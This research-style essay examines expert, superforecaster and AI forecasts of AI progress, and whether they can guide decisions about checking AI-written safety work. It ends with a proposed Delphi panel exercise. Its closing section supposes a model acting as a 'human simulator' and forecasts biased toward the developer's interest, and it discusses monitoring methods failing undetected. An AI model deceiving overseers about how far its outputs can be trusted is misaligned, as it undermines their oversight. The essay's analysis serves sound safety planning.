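LEAP sometimes has its panellists forecast the panel's own future opinion. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. An organiser could similarly ask whether most of the panel will consider a particular elicitation method reliable in 2030. This question would be easy to resolve, but the whole panel could judge the method reliable even if it were failing undetected.

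The answers to such questions are also easy to misread. In LEAP's first wave, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each in 2030 as the best match to reality. They then reported the answers as probabilities. But an expert who is certain that progress will fall halfway between slow and moderate might predict that half of the panel will choose each, without believing that slow progress has a 50% chance of happening. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the problem. According to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute has revised its report.

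### Track records

Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined the 69 of its 111 questions that had resolved clearly by June 2023. About 70% of the final forecasts beat a uniform guess over the range of possible answers, which would score 0. But the average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this kind on Metaculus. The subject was evidently hard to forecast, even with prize money on offer.

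The forecasts showed no overall bias because errors on different subjects cancelled out. When Prieto separated the forecasts by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though that could have been chance.

Prieto warns that some of the measures had little to do with AI. One was about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results give little evidence of how forecasters have adapted since.

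LEAP's experts have repeatedly forecast benchmark scores that were too low. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

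A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had together already solved three, so the new model added only two to the total. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast for 2030 was still too low, because the question resolves on the recorded score, but AI had improved less than the miss suggests.

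Other results point the same way, however:

- In spring 2026 LEAP's experts forecast how long a software task, measured in skilled-human time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, the evaluation organisation, measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.
- *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that experts and superforecasters expected certain dangerous biological capabilities no earlier than 2030, although later research indicated that AI already had some of them.
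- In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6% a year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these problems, and the proof that Alpöge found with Claude passed its machine checks in November 2026.

### Why skill with benchmarks may not carry over

Even if experts keep underestimating AI's progress, nobody knows in which direction to adjust their forecasts of how much work it will take to check AI outputs. For example, the median expert might expect a referee to need 100 hours to check an AI-written proof in 2028. If models improve faster than expected, their proofs may become so long and strange that a referee needs 300 hours. Or the models may write every proof in Lean, and the referee may need only five hours to compare the formal statement with the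 claim.

The hours people spend checking AI outputs, and whether companies pay for audits, also depend on habits and budgets. This makes them more like the real-world measures that Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate than like benchmark scores.

Forecasters predicting benchmark scores can start from a published trend. They have much less to extrapolate from when predicting how many hours people will spend checking AI's work or how many errors those people will miss, because nobody regularly publishes those figures.

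The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to find the panellists who did best on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. This is sensible, but benchmark scores tend to rise together. If ten questions all resolve higher than most people expected, a forecaster who is optimistic about everything will look skilled on all of them. To distinguish skill from optimism, the organiser needs some questions that optimists get wrong, such as whether a method that worked on small models will fail in production.

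### Objections to long-range forecasting

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past long-range forecasting exercises to help judge how far his employer, Open Philanthropy, should rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He concluded that we can learn very little from those exercises.

Many old forecasts were too vague to grade. In 1964 someone predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000 at about 232 million, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

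Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities and often had no clear incentive to be accurate. Organisers seldom compared the results with a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, so nobody could tell whether the forecasts had been difficult. Few studies could show which methods had improved forecasts, or whether the lessons applied to the forecasts Muehlhauser's employer needed.

An organiser today can avoid most of these faults by defining the terms, collecting probabilities, rewarding accuracy and recording a baseline forecast that assumes nothing changes. She must still wait ten years for the results. Muehlhauser's review is therefore a reason to be unsure about long-range forecasts, not evidence that they fail.

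Better evidence has since appeared. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to forecast slow-moving political changes up to 25 years ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports that their Brier score over 25 years was 0.07. This is less impressive than it sounds, because if only 8% of such changes happen, somebody who forecasts 8% every time also scores about 0.07. The study also covered slow-moving changes, whereas AI is changing quickly.

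#### Sempere's hurdles

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, written by the forecaster Sempere in 2023, gives a longer list of difficulties. One is that people become good forecasters by practising on short-term questions, where predicting little change is usually right. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and one forecaster says 2% every year while another says 0%. After ten years, there is an 82% chance that no disaster has occurred and the second forecaster has the better record. The problem is worse for elicitation, because a method can fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the careless forecaster's record intact.

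Sempere also complains that the ideas people care about are imprecise. A colleague of his knew of at least five definitions of human-level AI. One remedy is to ask several overlapping questions and combine them into an index. For elicitation, the questions could cover average accuracy, worst-case accuracy, calibration and warning. This makes more work for the organiser and a duller task for forecasters.

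Another complaint is that AI forecasts rarely inform decisions. The first questions in the Metaculus tournament included how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030 and what share of the American economy software would make up. Sempere would rather ask whether particular safety research programmes will succeed, though he admits such questions may be harder to resolve.

Some questions resolve only when it is too late to act, and some outcomes would make the reward for predicting them lose its value. For example, a prize would be worth little to forecasters if AI made everybody extremely rich. Forecasters can use nearer events as imperfect proxies.

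Sempere's deepest objection is that the right possibility may not have occurred to anyone. For example, few people who were thinking about AI's dangers foresaw the rise of language models. A later post, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, suggests that good forecasts may reach a few years ahead in geopolitics, but that the limit might be much shorter in AI. Sempere answers his own objection by saying that the alternatives may be worse. A written scenario can assume even more about the future, and it gives no signal when all the author's ideas are wrong.

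These objections count heavily against asking what elicitation will be like in 2040, but much less against asking about 2028, provided forecasters reserve some probability for developments nobody has described. Sempere himself thinks forecasting does reasonably well compared with other ways people have tried to foresee AI's dangers.

### Whom to ask

People who work at AI companies know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's staff, for example, knew that an elicitation method had made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4 before anyone else could read about it. But employees may own shares in their company, and confidentiality may keep them from giving their real reasons for a forecast. An insider who has seen a monitoring method fail might be able to lower her forecast but not explain why, so she would seem merely pessimistic.

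Insiders' forecasts are worth considering despite their interests. Murphy and colleagues contrast the heads of leading laboratories, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, with a panel that mostly expected slower progress. Since then, the panel's benchmark forecasts have repeatedly proved too low. The laboratory heads gain from predicting rapid progress, but they also had better information.

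Generalist forecasters have proven records and usually no stake in the answer. They also seem to work harder than experts. LEAP's superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 for the experts, and 47% of their written reasons were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. But they lack technical knowledge, so a superforecaster may not realise that a method tested only on balanced data is likely to fail when dangerous cases are rare.

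The choice between these groups seems to matter little on ordinary questions. LEAP found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and its superforecasters expected only slightly less progress. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

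Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. No comparable test exists for forecasts about checking AI's work, so an organiser has no good reason to rely on either group alone.

Both groups may also lack practical experience of checking. Journal referees, financial auditors and people who test computer security know how long a careful check takes and how often a second reader finds something the first missed. They are easy to overlook because few of them count as AI experts.

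The mix of insiders and outsiders on a panel affects the result when the two groups disagree. Suppose every insider says 80% and every outsider says 40%. The median is 80% with 12 insiders and eight outsiders, but falls to 40% with eight insiders and 12 outsiders, even though no one has changed their mind. The organiser should therefore publish each group's forecasts as well as the overall median.

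### A workable exercise

Suppose a developer must decide in January 2028 whether to accept AI-written safety studies after checking only a sample of them. The following exercise could inform that decision. It adapts the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and then revise their own.

1. **Fix the decision first.** The developer states in advance what it will do at each level of the forecast. For example, it might accept sampling if the panel expects fewer than 1% of the accepted studies to contain a serious error, and pay for full review otherwise. Forecasters tend to take more care over questions that they know will be used. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests a similar arrangement for funders, who could promise to release money when a trusted forecast of some danger reaches 5%, 50% or 75%.

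2. **Recruit a mixed panel.** Forty people would be enough, with ten each from AI companies, independent safety research, generalist forecasting and professional checking. An organiser outside the company draws names at random from published lists, records who refuses and asks everyone to declare their interests. Choosing forecasters with sympathetic views and asking them leading questions would turn the exercise into propaganda.

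3. **Share the evidence.** Everyone receives the same file of experiments, including failed ones, and people who disagree about the subject check it for omissions. Company staff can submit unpublished results through the organiser, who removes identifying details. A mistake in the file affects every forecast. LEAP's panellists forecast the share of American working hours that AI will assist after reading that it was currently 2%, but a later version of the same study implied about 4%. The organiser could give half of the panel the current figures only after their first forecasts, to measure how far the figures pull the answers.

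4. **Collect independent first forecasts.** Panellists answer alone, before any discussion. For quantities, they give a range. One might expect the share of accepted studies with a serious error to be 2%, with a one-in-four chance that it is below 0.5% and a one-in-four chance that it is above 6%. The median alone would hide how unsure she is.

5. **Ask for reasons.** Each panellist writes a paragraph and names the one finding that would most change the forecast. These findings suggest what to test next, even if the forecasts turn out to be poor.

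6. **Discuss and revise.** The organiser circulates the answers and reasons without names, so that a junior auditor's point gets the same hearing as a famous researcher's. Panellists then forecast again. If the answers move closer together, people may have learned something or may simply have conformed. The organiser keeps both rounds and later compares their accuracy on the questions that resolve first.

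7. **Add conditional questions.** LEAP's recent surveys ask for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for example, the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The same form suits elicitation, and it also exposes contradictions. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks that elicitation will be reliable enough with probability 20% if progress is rapid and 50% otherwise. Her overall forecast should be 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 41%. If she has written 60%, she needs to reconsider one of the numbers.

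8. **Repeat and date everything.** The panel answers the same questions every six months, and the organiser keeps the old answers. To see whether opinion has moved, she compares only people who answered both times, since otherwise a change in membership can look like a change of mind. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact in 2025 and again in 2026. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale.

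The organiser would score questions that resolve within a year or two in the ordinary way, and could use the methods for unverifiable outcomes for the rest. The organiser should publish the full spread of answers, because people can dispute whether a summary is fair. For example, Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the Institute's post about one LEAP survey lacked nuance that was in the full report.

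If each of the forty experts spends eight hours, a round takes 320 hours. Eight hours is far more than LEAP requires of each person and far less than the Institute's adversarial collaboration did. The time is worth spending if it prevents a developer from accepting hundreds of faulty studies. But if the file contains no trial on a commercial model, even careful experts will still be guessing about the most important point.

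### AI forecasters on the panel

AI now forecasts near-term events about as well as the best people, so an organiser would be unwise to leave it out. It can also help human panellists. *AI-augmented predictions* describes an experiment in which 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those who could consult one of two advanced assistants were between 24% and 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. The researchers designed one of the two assistants to give poor advice, by making it overconfident and prone to neglect base rates. That assistant still improved accuracy, so part of the benefit may have come from talking the question through.

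Using AI participants to forecast this subject is circular, though. If the organiser asks a model whether people will be able to trust models' unchecked answers in 2028, the forecast is itself an unchecked answer. An honest model and a human simulator might both answer yes.

A model's good record of forecasting elections and prices only partly resolves the circularity of relying on AI to forecast whether AI outputs can be trusted, for the reasons that apply to any stand-in task. The developer that trained the model also has an interest in a favourable answer. The model could have absorbed that bias without anyone intending it, and its forecasts of oil prices would not reveal the bias.

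AI can also make the panellists' forecasts less independent. If all 40 panellists consult the same assistant and their errors become correlated at 0.3, the panel is equivalent to about three independent forecasters by the earlier formula. Panellists should therefore make their first forecasts without AI and say whether they used it for the second.

The organiser can then enter several AI systems from different developers as a separate group. Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, offers a model for presenting the results. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and three AI systems side by side, with the AI systems' reasons. But the forecasts come from different dates between June and August, so some forecasters had later news than others. An organiser should collect all forecasts on the same day.

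The reasons an AI gives for a forecast are likely to be more useful than its probability, because researchers may be able to test the reasons right away. For example, a model might forecast a 70% chance that an elicitation method will fail because the method will confuse truth with the user's opinion whenever the prompt mentions a professor. Nobody can check the 70% in advance, but a researcher can test the claim about professors the same day.
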